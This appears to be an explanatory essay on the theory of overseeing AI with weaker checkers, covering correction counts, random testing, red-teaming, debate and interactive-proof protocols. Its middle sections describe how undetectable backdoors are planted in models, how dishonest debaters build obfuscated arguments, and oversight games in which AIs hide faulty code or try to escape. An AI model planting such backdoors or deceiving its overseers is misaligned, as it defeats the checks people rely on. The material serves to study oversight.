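Kumar and colleagues show that with random errors, the number of corrections must grow at least in proportion to the number of features, whichever rules the learner proposes. The worst case grows no faster, because a learner that starts with the full list removes at least one feature after every correction and so never needs more than 20. Random errors produce large savings in the single-phrase example because the class is simple and the worst checker is exceptionally unhelpful. They save much less when the Littlestone dimension is high, as it is for the feature list. A helpful teacher needs two counterexamples to teach a box-shaped rule in any number of dimensions, while the number of random counterexamples needed grows with the number of dimensions.

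This teacher knows the target and how the learner will react to each correction. A weak overseer knows neither, so these counts are a limit on what oversight could achieve, not a forecast. The learner and teacher could also cheat by agreeing on a code in which the choice of example identifies the target. For learners that take earlier examples into account, Kumar and colleagues prevent this by requiring the learner to keep its current rule when further examples agree with it.

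An ordinary checker that has found several errors in a proposal can still choose which to report, as the helpful teacher does. In the single-phrase example, a checker that has noticed both errors should report the harmful answer.

### What users and testers report

Users report an error only if they notice it and choose to mention it, so their reports are not simply random counterexamples drawn from everyday requests. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found 101 cases of feedback in 300 conversations with chatbots. Users pointed out an error and supplied a correction in 18 cases, and said only that the answer was wrong in 13. They more often rephrased their request (37) or asked for clarification (24). The other 9 cases were positive. So only about a fifth of the critical feedback included the correction that the faster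 results assume, though a rephrased request also gives some idea of what the user wanted.

Many errors get no feedback. In a set of 100 conversations from 2019, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues used for comparison, annotators had marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Some feedback also isn't evidence about a shared target. In the 2026 study, a model judged that 47.9% of the real complaints would apply to every user who asked the same question. The rest included requests such as making a pasta recipe vegan, which reflect one user's preference.

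Some evidence suggests that users' reports are lopsided in a way that matters for the theorem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of conversations and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the conversations, they saw that users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. Some users praised the model to encourage it while trying to get round its safety training.

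In the single-phrase example, the person who sends the forbidden phrase and gets an answer is the least likely to report the mistake. If users report only needless refusals, the assistant may again need up to 1,023 corrections. Users do seem to stay quiet about harmful answers they wanted, but the evidence that they readily report refusals is weaker. Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses that Liu, Zhang and Choi sampled and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so these data don't show that users are especially quick to complain about them.

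A test suite is closer to what the theorem needs. If it runs its tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it is an order-induced generator, and the developer can know the order. The guarantee then covers only the inputs in the suite. Testers who try random requests could also count how many corrections it takes before the first error appears only after n tries, a measure Braverman and colleagues propose for future work. The error rate at that point is roughly 1 in n, which gives an overseer a target when a perfect model isn't achievable.

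Human red-teamers mostly look for harmful behaviour, so they mostly report the kind of counterexample that helps in the single-phrase example, but they first have to find the forbidden phrase. Automated red-teaming can search much faster, but the counterexamples it finds are unlikely to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. According to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), methods that train an attacker by reinforcement learning often settle on one successful attack and keep using it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore measures how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated attackers find more faults than people do within a fixed list of harms, attack types and contexts, but argues that the omissions from such lists follow a pattern.

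A narrow attacker can still be symmetric, because the definition allows the checker's choice to depend on the earlier proposals. But an attacker trained against a particular model looks for inputs that model handles badly, and there is no reason to expect it to find the same inputs if the model and the target changed places. The learner in the theorem also needs the attacker's rule for choosing errors, which the developer can't write down. If the attacker keeps finding small variations on one fault, each correction may rule out very little, and the count could be nearer to the worst case than to 2d + 1.

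Researchers could test for symmetry by training two models to follow different known rules, having the red-teamers look for errors in the first as judged by the second's rule, and then swapping the roles. If the red-teamers found the same inputs about equally often both ways, the symmetric bound would be a reasonable guide for them. There seems to be no published experiment like this, so the low counts still depend on an assumption about testers that the evidence on users gives some reason to doubt.

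## When a weaker checker fails to find errors

The counts of corrections all assume that the checker finds an error whenever a proposal contains one. In the cut-off example, the assistant needed seven corrections to reach the right cut-off. Suppose the checker has a 90% chance of catching each wrong proposal, independently of the others. It will catch all seven 48% of the time. Otherwise, it approves a wrong cut-off and the loop stops there. If the chance is 50%, the assistant reaches the right cut-off less than 1% of the time.

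### Why approving is harder than objecting

A checker needs only one error to reject a proposal, but approving it means claiming that it is correct on every input. Suppose an AI agent writes a program that decides who may open a file, using 60 yes-or-no facts about the user and the file. A security officer can quickly check any one combination of facts against the company's rules. But there are 2^60 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion every second would take 36 years to check them all.

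Complexity theorists describe this asymmetry with two classes of yes-or-no questions. In *NP*, every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does this program make a mistake?" is in NP as long as someone can quickly judge a single case, because the case that the program gets wrong is the proof. In *coNP*, every "no" has such a proof. "Is this program right in every case?" is in coNP, because one wrong case proves that it isn't. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most theorists expect that they do. If so, no system of short written proofs covers every correct program, and even a very capable AI could not always hand the checker one. (Interactive proofs, in which the checker also asks questions, can go further.)

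The standard problem in NP is *3-SAT*. It asks whether some way of setting a list of variables to true or false satisfies a whole list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives. A search for mistakes in a program can take this form, which is why SKETCH could use a SAT solver as its checker. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms for 3-SAT that run in less than exponential time, which most theorists had thought impossible. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables is

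2^(c × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant c. The older algorithms took 2^(c × n), so the improvement lies in the fraction log log n / √log n. With logarithms to base 2, this fraction is 1 for 65,536 variables and is still 0.75 for 2^64 variables. The discovery matters a great deal to theorists but does little for a checker with a real program to examine. Both algorithms can also count solutions, as Anthropic (2026) notes in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, so a checker with enough computing time could learn how many inputs a program gets wrong.

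These limits apply to the hardest cases. SKETCH's solver handled part of a real cipher, and many programs are easier to check. But an overseer who relies on a complete search needs reason to think that the AI's proposals are easy enough to check this way.

### Random tests instead of a complete search

Angluin's 1988 paper offers a substitute for the complete search. The checker chooses an error rate e that it can tolerate and a chance d of being wrong about it. It tries each proposal on randomly drawn inputs and accepts the proposal if none of them reveals an error. For proposal number i, it needs this many tests, rounded up:

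(1/e) × (ln(1/d) + i × ln 2)

To derive this, suppose a proposal is wrong on more than a fraction e of inputs. Each random test misses the errors with a probability below 1 − e, so m independent tests all miss them with a probability below (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−e × m). The learner may make many proposals, and the chances of accepting a wrong one add up. To keep the total at or below d, the checker allows a chance of d/2 for the first proposal, d/4 for the second and d/2^i for the i-th. Setting exp(−e × m) equal to d/2^i and solving for m gives the formula.

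With d = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

| Tolerated error rate | Tests for the first proposal | Tests for the tenth proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 369 | 993 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,889 | 99,273 |
| 1 in a million | About 3.7 million | About 9.9 million |

The checker has to run more tests on each new proposal. If it ran 300 tests every time, it would have about a 5% chance of passing a proposal with a 1% error rate. Over twenty such proposals, it would have a 63% chance of passing at least one.

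Lowering the tolerated error rate, e, takes many more extra tests than raising confidence by lowering d. At a tolerated rate of 1 in 100, making d a thousand times smaller adds 691 tests, while making e a thousand times smaller multiplies the number of tests by a thousand. If a person needs a minute to judge each output, 3.7 million tests take about 31 years of full-time work.

The tests also have to be new each time. A model that has trained on the test inputs may pass because it has learned them. And every verdict has to be correct, since the formula doesn't account for a tester who misses an error in an output they check.

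The low average number of proposals for symmetric checkers also holds for random testing, though the loop may end with a proposal that is slightly wrong. Braverman and colleagues let an order-induced checker accept a proposal when it matches the target on every input in the checker's list, and a batch of random tests is such a list.

An assistant can be only "slightly wrong" overall and still be wrong about everything that matters. In the single-phrase example, an assistant that refuses phrase 17 instead of phrase 600 is wrong about 2 of 1,024 phrases. If the checker draws phrases at random, that is an error rate of 0.2%, which is within a tolerance of 1%. All 1,023 wrong rules have this error rate, so they all count as good enough. The assistant passes 369 tests about half the time, and the guarantee still holds when it does.

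### When use differs from testing

The tolerated error rate applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose one test request in 10,000 is in Icelandic, and the assistant answers every Icelandic request wrongly. A batch of 369 tests has a 96% chance of containing no Icelandic, so the assistant will almost certainly pass. If a bank in Reykjavik then adopts the assistant and half of the bank's requests are in Icelandic, the assistant will get at least half of the bank's requests wrong.

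The overseer can bound the error rate in use if it knows how much use can differ from testing. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most k × e. In the Icelandic case k is 5,000, so a tolerance of 1% in testing gives a bound far above 100%, which guarantees nothing. A user who searches for failures makes the problem worse, because nearly all of that user's requests may be ones that testers never tried.

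Rare errors also add up. An assistant with an error rate of one in a million that handles 100 million requests a day makes about 100 errors a day. This may be acceptable for spelling mistakes, but not for instructions that help someone make a weapon. Suppose the overseer wants to expect no more than one error over the assistant's lifetime. If the assistant will handle N requests, the tolerated error rate is 1/N, and the formula requires about 3.7 × N tests for the first proposal, which is more than the number of requests the assistant will ever receive.

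An overseer who knows which kinds of requests are dangerous can use far fewer tests by testing those separately. If one request in 10,000 concerns weapons, then 369 tests on weapons requests alone can show that the assistant gets at most 1% of them wrong, which amounts to at most one harmful error per million requests overall. Showing the same thing by testing across all requests would take about 3.7 million tests. Testing separately doesn't help with dangerous kinds of requests that nobody thought to list.

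### Errors that no efficient tester can find

So far the checker has missed errors through bad luck or a poor choice of tests, but someone can also hide errors on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a *backdoor*. Anyone with its secret key can work out how to change an application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

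One of their methods works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a code attached to a message, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would. To trigger the backdoor without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two models differ, even with full access to the altered model's internals. A procedure is "efficient" if its running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

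The method does not try to hide the signature check itself, so an inspector who reads the model's code might notice it. The inspector could then reasonably reject the model, but could not give the learner a counterexample.

A second method hides even the existence of the backdoor. It applies to networks with one hidden layer in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the bank's own data and changes only the way it draws the random numbers. Nobody can then efficiently distinguish the weights from those of an honestly trained network. But the attacker makes the same change to every input, so, unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can trigger the backdoor on any other.

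Training a large language model adjusts all its layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor of the second kind would survive that. They did show that any network can be rebuilt to give the same answers but no longer change under gradient descent, the standard training method. With such a network, the loop would fail even if the checker found an error, because training on the correction would have no effect.

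These theorems are about a malicious developer with a key, so they give no reason to expect that ordinary training produces such errors by itself. But they limit what any scheme based on testing can guarantee, because a stronger AI that writes programs or trains other models for people could do what the loan company did.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit in the other direction for attackers who can plant a backdoor only by adding labelled examples to the training data. The model must learn the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule to about the same accuracy, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.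 The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This rules out one way of planting a perfectly hidden backdoor, but it doesn't help a checker much in finding a first counterexample, because the defender starts with examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. A checker who had those would already have found the error. Kaneko also excludes attackers who write to the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, the methods Goldwasser and colleagues used.

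Since detection may be impossible, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank could add random noise to each application and average the model's answers over several noisy copies, so that small changes to an application have little effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but too much noise makes the model useless. The bank could counter the second method by supplying the random numbers itself.

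### Whether the 2026 attacks on cryptography change this

A backdoor of this kind stays hidden only while certain mathematical problems remain hard, and AI made progress on several such problems in 2026.

The signature method needs *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. None would exist if every problem in NP had an efficient algorithm. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't come close to showing that, because their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected systems. If a backdoor used one of them, a tester might now be able to trigger it. But an attacker can use almost any signature scheme, so the theorem needs only one that is secure.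 The companies stated that the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

The second method depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The hard problem is to find a grid point very close to the origin. As Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, cryptographers use both generic lattices and structured ones, whose algebraic patterns make them faster to work with. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the patterns in some structured lattices. It outperforms older attacks only on lattices far larger than those in use.

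Goldwasser and colleagues' proof relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, with no special structure, so this attack doesn't apply to it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and that some of its other findings strengthened the theory behind them. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) also concludes that the work does not weaken unstructured lattices. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the cryptographers' review supports her conclusion.

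The assumption behind the second method therefore seems to hold. Part of the evidence for it is that a strong AI looked for an attack and didn't find one, which is the same kind of evidence as a passed test. A version of the second method for another type of network relies on the difficulty of finding a *planted clique*, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. The lattice results have no bearing on that problem.

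### How detection changes with the gap in ability

Experiments can show how often weaker overseers miss errors in practice. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other. They used the Elo system from chess to rate each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent, then compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Under Elo, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven.

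| Game | What the overseer has to do | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two AIs is arguing for the right answer | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Flag a program with a planted fault | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
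| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improved, escaping AIs hardly did | 9.4% |

The percentages are estimates of how often a chain of overseers would succeed, not measured detection rates. In the chain, each trusted model helps to oversee a stronger one, and every link has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated the estimates from lines fitted to the ratings, using the number of links that gave the best result. The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

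Backdoor Code is the game closest to a search for counterexamples. The attacker changes a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on one input of the attacker's choice. The overseer reads the program and decides whether it looks suspicious. In the games that the models actually played, even the best attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers won more often because more of their altered programs worked, but they were no better at getting the working ones past the overseer. So the experiment gives little evidence that detection gets harder as the attacker improves, although the estimate of 10% may suggest that it does.

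The games are a doubtful guide to oversight today for two reasons. First, the overseer in Backdoor Code only has to be suspicious, not name the bad input, which would be harder. Second, the players were models from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o, which Engels and colleagues prompted to be deceptive. The researchers describe the planted faults as often obvious to humans. Current models could probably both hide and find faults better, but these results don't show which ability has grown faster.

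In the 2026 experiments on cross-model disagreement, a stronger checker tended to help with factual questions but not with exam questions. How much a gap in ability matters seems to depend heavily on the task, so a detection rate measured on one task is poor evidence about the rate on another.

### AI tools that search on the checker's behalf

A weak checker can have an AI tool search for errors and keep only the easier job of confirming what the tool finds. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported had always been present in the mathematics of systems that experts had long relied on. AI-assisted searches can evidently find errors that people have missed for years. However, the announcement doesn't include how many attempts failed or what the models overlooked.

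Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, measured how often AI models fail to find a counterexample to a false statement. They removed one condition from each of a set of undergraduate mathematics theorems, keeping the statements this made false. A model then had to produce a counterexample, and a short program checked whether it met the remaining conditions and violated the conclusion. Six commercial models found a valid counterexample to between 42% and 58% of 201 false statements on the first attempt. With eight attempts, the best result was 77%.

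These rates are probably too high to apply to harder searches. Zouak and colleagues tested only statements for which another AI model had already found a valid counterexample, so the test contained no errors that such models could not find.

When a tool reports an error, the checker doesn't have to trust the tool, because a program can check the counterexample. In this experiment the program typically took about an eighth of a second, and a human audit of 177 of its decisions found 97.7% correct. A counterexample that passed such a check would be good evidence even if the tool were unreliable or hostile.

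When the tool finds no error, the checker depends on it entirely. Suppose half of all proposals are wrong and the tool finds an error in 58% of those. A proposal in which it finds no error still has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the tool made eight attempts per proposal and together they caught 77% of the wrong ones, that chance would fall to 19%. The checker can calculate this only if it knows how often the tool misses errors of the relevant kind.

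The checker can test the tool by planting known errors and counting how many it catches. If the tool catches all of 100 independently planted errors, the checker can be about 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 3% of errors like those. But a stronger AI may make mistakes that nobody knows how to plant. The tool may also share the AI's blind spots if the two come from the same training, or may not report errors it detects if it has been trained to favour the AI. An AI tool would also miss a cryptographic backdoor, just as a person would, since the theorem covers every efficient tester.

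Training a model to find errors can also make it worse at recognising correct statements. Zouak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on examples of counterexamples. Before this training it recognised 27% of a set of true theorems as true, and afterwards it recognised none, because it had learned to produce something that looked like a counterexample to any statement. Further training, with a reward only for counterexamples that passed the check, raised the figure to about 65%. A separate reward scheme that gave partial credit for meeting some of the conditions worked equally well for finding counterexamples but raised the figure to only 34%. Where a program can check each counterexample, invented ones only waste time. For open-ended behaviour there is often no such program, so the weak checker has to decide whether an alleged error is real.

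CIRG, the group of cryptographers that reviewed Anthropic's lattice results, used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate its cost, so it relied on AI to judge what another AI had found. The group also urged AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort had gone into each. An overseer needs the same kind of record from any tool that reports no errors.

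## How proofs and debate reduce the checker's work

A checker who searches a proposal for errors and finds none still doesn't know whether the proposal is right. The checker can instead accept an answer only if the AI also supplies evidence for it, in a form they can examine even if they couldn't have found the answer themselves.

### Certificates and machine-checked proofs

Solving a sudoku may take hours, but anyone can check a completed grid by confirming that it keeps the printed digits and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the numbers 1 to 9. The completed grid is a *certificate*, meaning evidence that is easy to check however hard it was to find. The checker doesn't need to trust whoever filled it in.

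A claim that a sudoku has no solution is harder to certify than a claim that it has one, because no single grid shows it. A mathematical proof can show it, but may be very long. If someone writes the proof in a language with exact rules, such as Lean, a small program can check that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. The program checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

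A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than six months to read a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer could still check every line, using a program that could never have found the proof.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function, a particular function of complex numbers, is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on and at points whose real part is ½. If someone defined the function wrongly in Lean, so that its only zeros were −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement would be true but worthless, and Lean would still accept a proof of it. Reviewers therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof assumes no extra axioms, which is far less work than reading 17 million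 lines.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also warns that when a system turns an informal argument into a formal one, the formal theorem may not match the original claim. This risk is fairly small for a famous conjecture that thousands of mathematicians can state, but much larger for a claim such as "this assistant gives harmless advice", which nobody knows how to write in Lean.

### Evidence from answering questions

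An AI can also provide evidence by answering questions that the checker chooses. Suppose an AI with a camera tells a colour-blind checker that two otherwise identical socks are different colours. The checker hides the socks, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the socks are the same colour, the AI can only guess. It would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, so 20 right answers are strong evidence of a difference that the checker cannot see.

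In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier*, who asks questions partly at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may convince the verifier of a false one except with a small probability. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that such proofs exist for every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. This class includes the problem of determining whether a program is right in every case, if someone can judge each case quickly.

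Shamir's method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, but many oversight tasks depend on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Theorists represent such judgements as an *oracle*, which answers questions but cannot be inspected. In this literature, the oracle is separate from the checker, and both the prover and the verifier can consult it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that may consult such an oracle.

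### Two AIs arguing before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI. Both AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes there are up to 1,024. The answer is 172, but Alice says 173. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and claims 97 up to 512 and 76 above it. Bob knows that the first number is right and challenges the second. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again picks the part with the false count. After ten splits, Alice is defending a claim about one number, for instance that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides 1,001 by 7, gets 143, and Bob wins. The judge only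 has to check some additions and test one number.

For primes of up to 100 digits, about 330 splits would be enough. More generally, Irving and colleagues show that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly and the number of turns can grow with the problem. In a debate with two turns, Alice wins on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Alice can win a two-turn debate if there is a statement x for which the judge H sides with her whatever Bob's reply y is. Longer debates add more turns to this condition, and any problem in PSPACE can be written in this form. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds when the computation consults an oracle.

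In an early experiment, two agents argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a simple classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. No real AI could count the primes with up to 100 digits, so Alice and Bob couldn't hold that debate. Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They accept that only experiments can show where this is true. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. If both AIs prefer the same wrong answer, neither will point out the error.

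Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed the need for unlimited computing power. In their simplest version, Alice writes out her whole chain of reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is.

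They also have a version for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study. She estimates that three-quarters of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, a group of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who say it has a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate.

Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long task. The protocol therefore assumes that shifting every estimate by a small amount shifts the probability of the final answer by at most K times that amount. The number of ratings needed depends on K, not on the length of the task. Even if K were 1, the raters would have to rate the disputed step about 20 million times with the constants in the published protocol. A tighter analysis might greatly reduce this number.

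The efficient versions also require Alice to write out reasoning that people could check in full if they had the time. An AI that knows the answer some other way, for instance by recognising a pattern it can't explain, has no such reasoning to write out.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

The original form of debate avoids long written arguments by expanding only the disputed part, but this helps only if the honest debater knows which part to dispute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides knew was wrong somewhere although neither could find the flaw.

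They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and the number itself. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could find the factors by repeatedly splitting the range. Since he has to guess, the debate will nearly always end at a small range that really contains no factor, and Alice will win.

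Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge why nobody should expect him to find the factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano's method for building such an argument is to pick supporting claims that are each probably true if Alice's answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If she uses ten such claims to support a wrong answer, about five will be false. Alice can defend almost any answer this way without knowing which claims are false.

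Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if checking parts of it at random would expose a flaw. Random checks would do this if the argument is short enough, or if it could be wrong only by containing many flaws.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick one and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA example, Bob can give each of Alice's two statements a modest probability. Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she can't say whether his probabilities are too high or too low. If neither side can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

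Bob can provably do this with computing power comparable to Alice's. But he can also defeat some correct arguments by giving many of their steps slightly low probabilities. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps barely affect the conclusion. If she has no stable argument, the judge rejects a true claim, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let a false claim through. The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

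### Spot checks on a robust computation

*How to Avoid Debate* uses the other kind of argument that Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could trust, one that can be wrong only if it has many flaws. With such arguments, the checker doesn't need a second AI.

Suppose an AI has to report whether people would find most of 10,000 customer complaints justified. They would find only 3,000 justified, but the AI says that most are. To back up this claim, it has to misreport more than 2,000 judgements. If the checker picks ten complaints at random and asks a person about each, the chance of missing every false report is below 0.8^10, or about 11%.

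A computation is *ε-robust* for a given input if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The complaints task is 0.2-robust. In many tasks, one answer determines what to ask next, so the definition compares each claimed answer with the oracle's true answer to the question that follows from the earlier claimed answers.

The checker also has to stop the AI from inventing a convincing list as it goes along. The most efficient of the protocols for robust computations does this in four steps:

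1. The AI runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, after which it can't change an entry without the checker noticing.
3. It proves, with a standard interactive method, that the list behind the fingerprint leads to the output it claims.
4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, has the AI reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

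If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong. The chance that the checker picks none of these is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is never more than 14%. The checker can make this chance as small as it likes by repeating the protocol. The number of human judgements needed depends on ε, so a task with a million judgements needs no more checks than one with a thousand if ε is the same. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) develops versions in which the AI sends one short proof and the checker asks it no questions.

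Some restriction like robustness is unavoidable. Suppose an AI reviews a 10,000-line program, and a single malicious line makes the program unacceptable. The AI can hide that line with one false answer, and a checker who looks at ten random lines has a one in a thousand chance of catching it. Earlier work cited by Chen, Kalai and Xi proves that no efficient proof of this kind can cover every computation that consults an oracle.

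They suggest that people could make many tasks robust by asking several reviewers and taking the majority answer. This protects against a reviewer's mistake, but it doesn't help with the malicious line. If 101 people judge every line and all agree, the AI has to falsify only 51 of the 1,010,000 answers to change the verdict on that line. The computation is then robust only to about 0.005% of answers being wrong, and the checker would have to repeat tens of thousands of judgements, more than the 10,000 needed to review each line once. Debate can deal with a single malicious line with much less checking, provided that Bob is honest and can find it.

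A second protocol from the same paper needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness, but the oracle's answers must be values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so a false record almost certainly differs from the truth at a random point. Programmers can convert any database into such a polynomial, but the checker must be able to ask for the polynomial's value at points that match no database entry, and a person asked for a judgement couldn't answer such a question.

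### Questioning an AI that cannot remember

The fingerprint is secure only while certain mathematical problems remain hard, and AI is bringing such assumptions under closer scrutiny. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with the ability to restore the AI to an earlier state, which overseers could not do with a person.

In their protocol, the AI first runs the computation and records every step, including the oracle's answers. It encodes the record so that any two valid records would differ in many places. The checker then saves the AI's state. It asks for one symbol of the record at a time, restoring the saved state before each new request. The AI has no memory of its earlier answers, so it can't adjust later ones to fit them. Its answers are the same as if it had written the record down in advance.

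The checker uses a small number of symbols to test whether the record describes a valid computation with the claimed output. It then picks (ln 6)/ε (rounded up) of the oracle questions at random, recovers the recorded answers and compares them with the oracle's own. A false output can pass in three ways. An invalid record can pass the test (probability at most 1/12), the checker can recover a wrong symbol (at most 1/12), or all the sampled answers can be correct (at most 1/6). These bounds add up to 1/3, and each repetition of the protocol divides the total by at least three.

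The table compares the resources that the protocols for robust computations use, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The input has n bits and the output has m bits. The computation makes ℓ queries to the oracle in d stages, with later stages depending on earlier answers, and D is the length of its longest chain of steps.

| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | Checker's running time | Which dishonest provers it stops |
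|---|---|---|---|
| No cryptography, no rewinding | d/ε | d × (ε × ℓ × D + 1/ε + n) | All |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Those with limited computing power |
| Rewinding | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε, after preparation | All that the checker can fully rewind |

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a judge like the one in the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle was a classifier that takes six pixels of a handwritten digit and outputs whether its guess is, for example, a 5. The computation ran the classifier on up to 2^26 (about 67 million) random sets of pixels and reported whether most of the answers were yes. The checker needed a median of about 76 questions for every size of computation. This agrees with the theory, since ε was about 0.31 and (1 − 0.31)^76 is less than one in a trillion. For the largest computations, the checker took about an eighth of the time needed to run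 the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the checker didn't need a prover for this task. It could have estimated the majority answer among the 67 million by sampling about 76 of them. The protocol is useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than count them. The researchers also selected images for which the computation was robust, and the prover was honest in the runs they report. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and what resources it uses, but the evidence that it stops a dishonest prover comes from the theorem.

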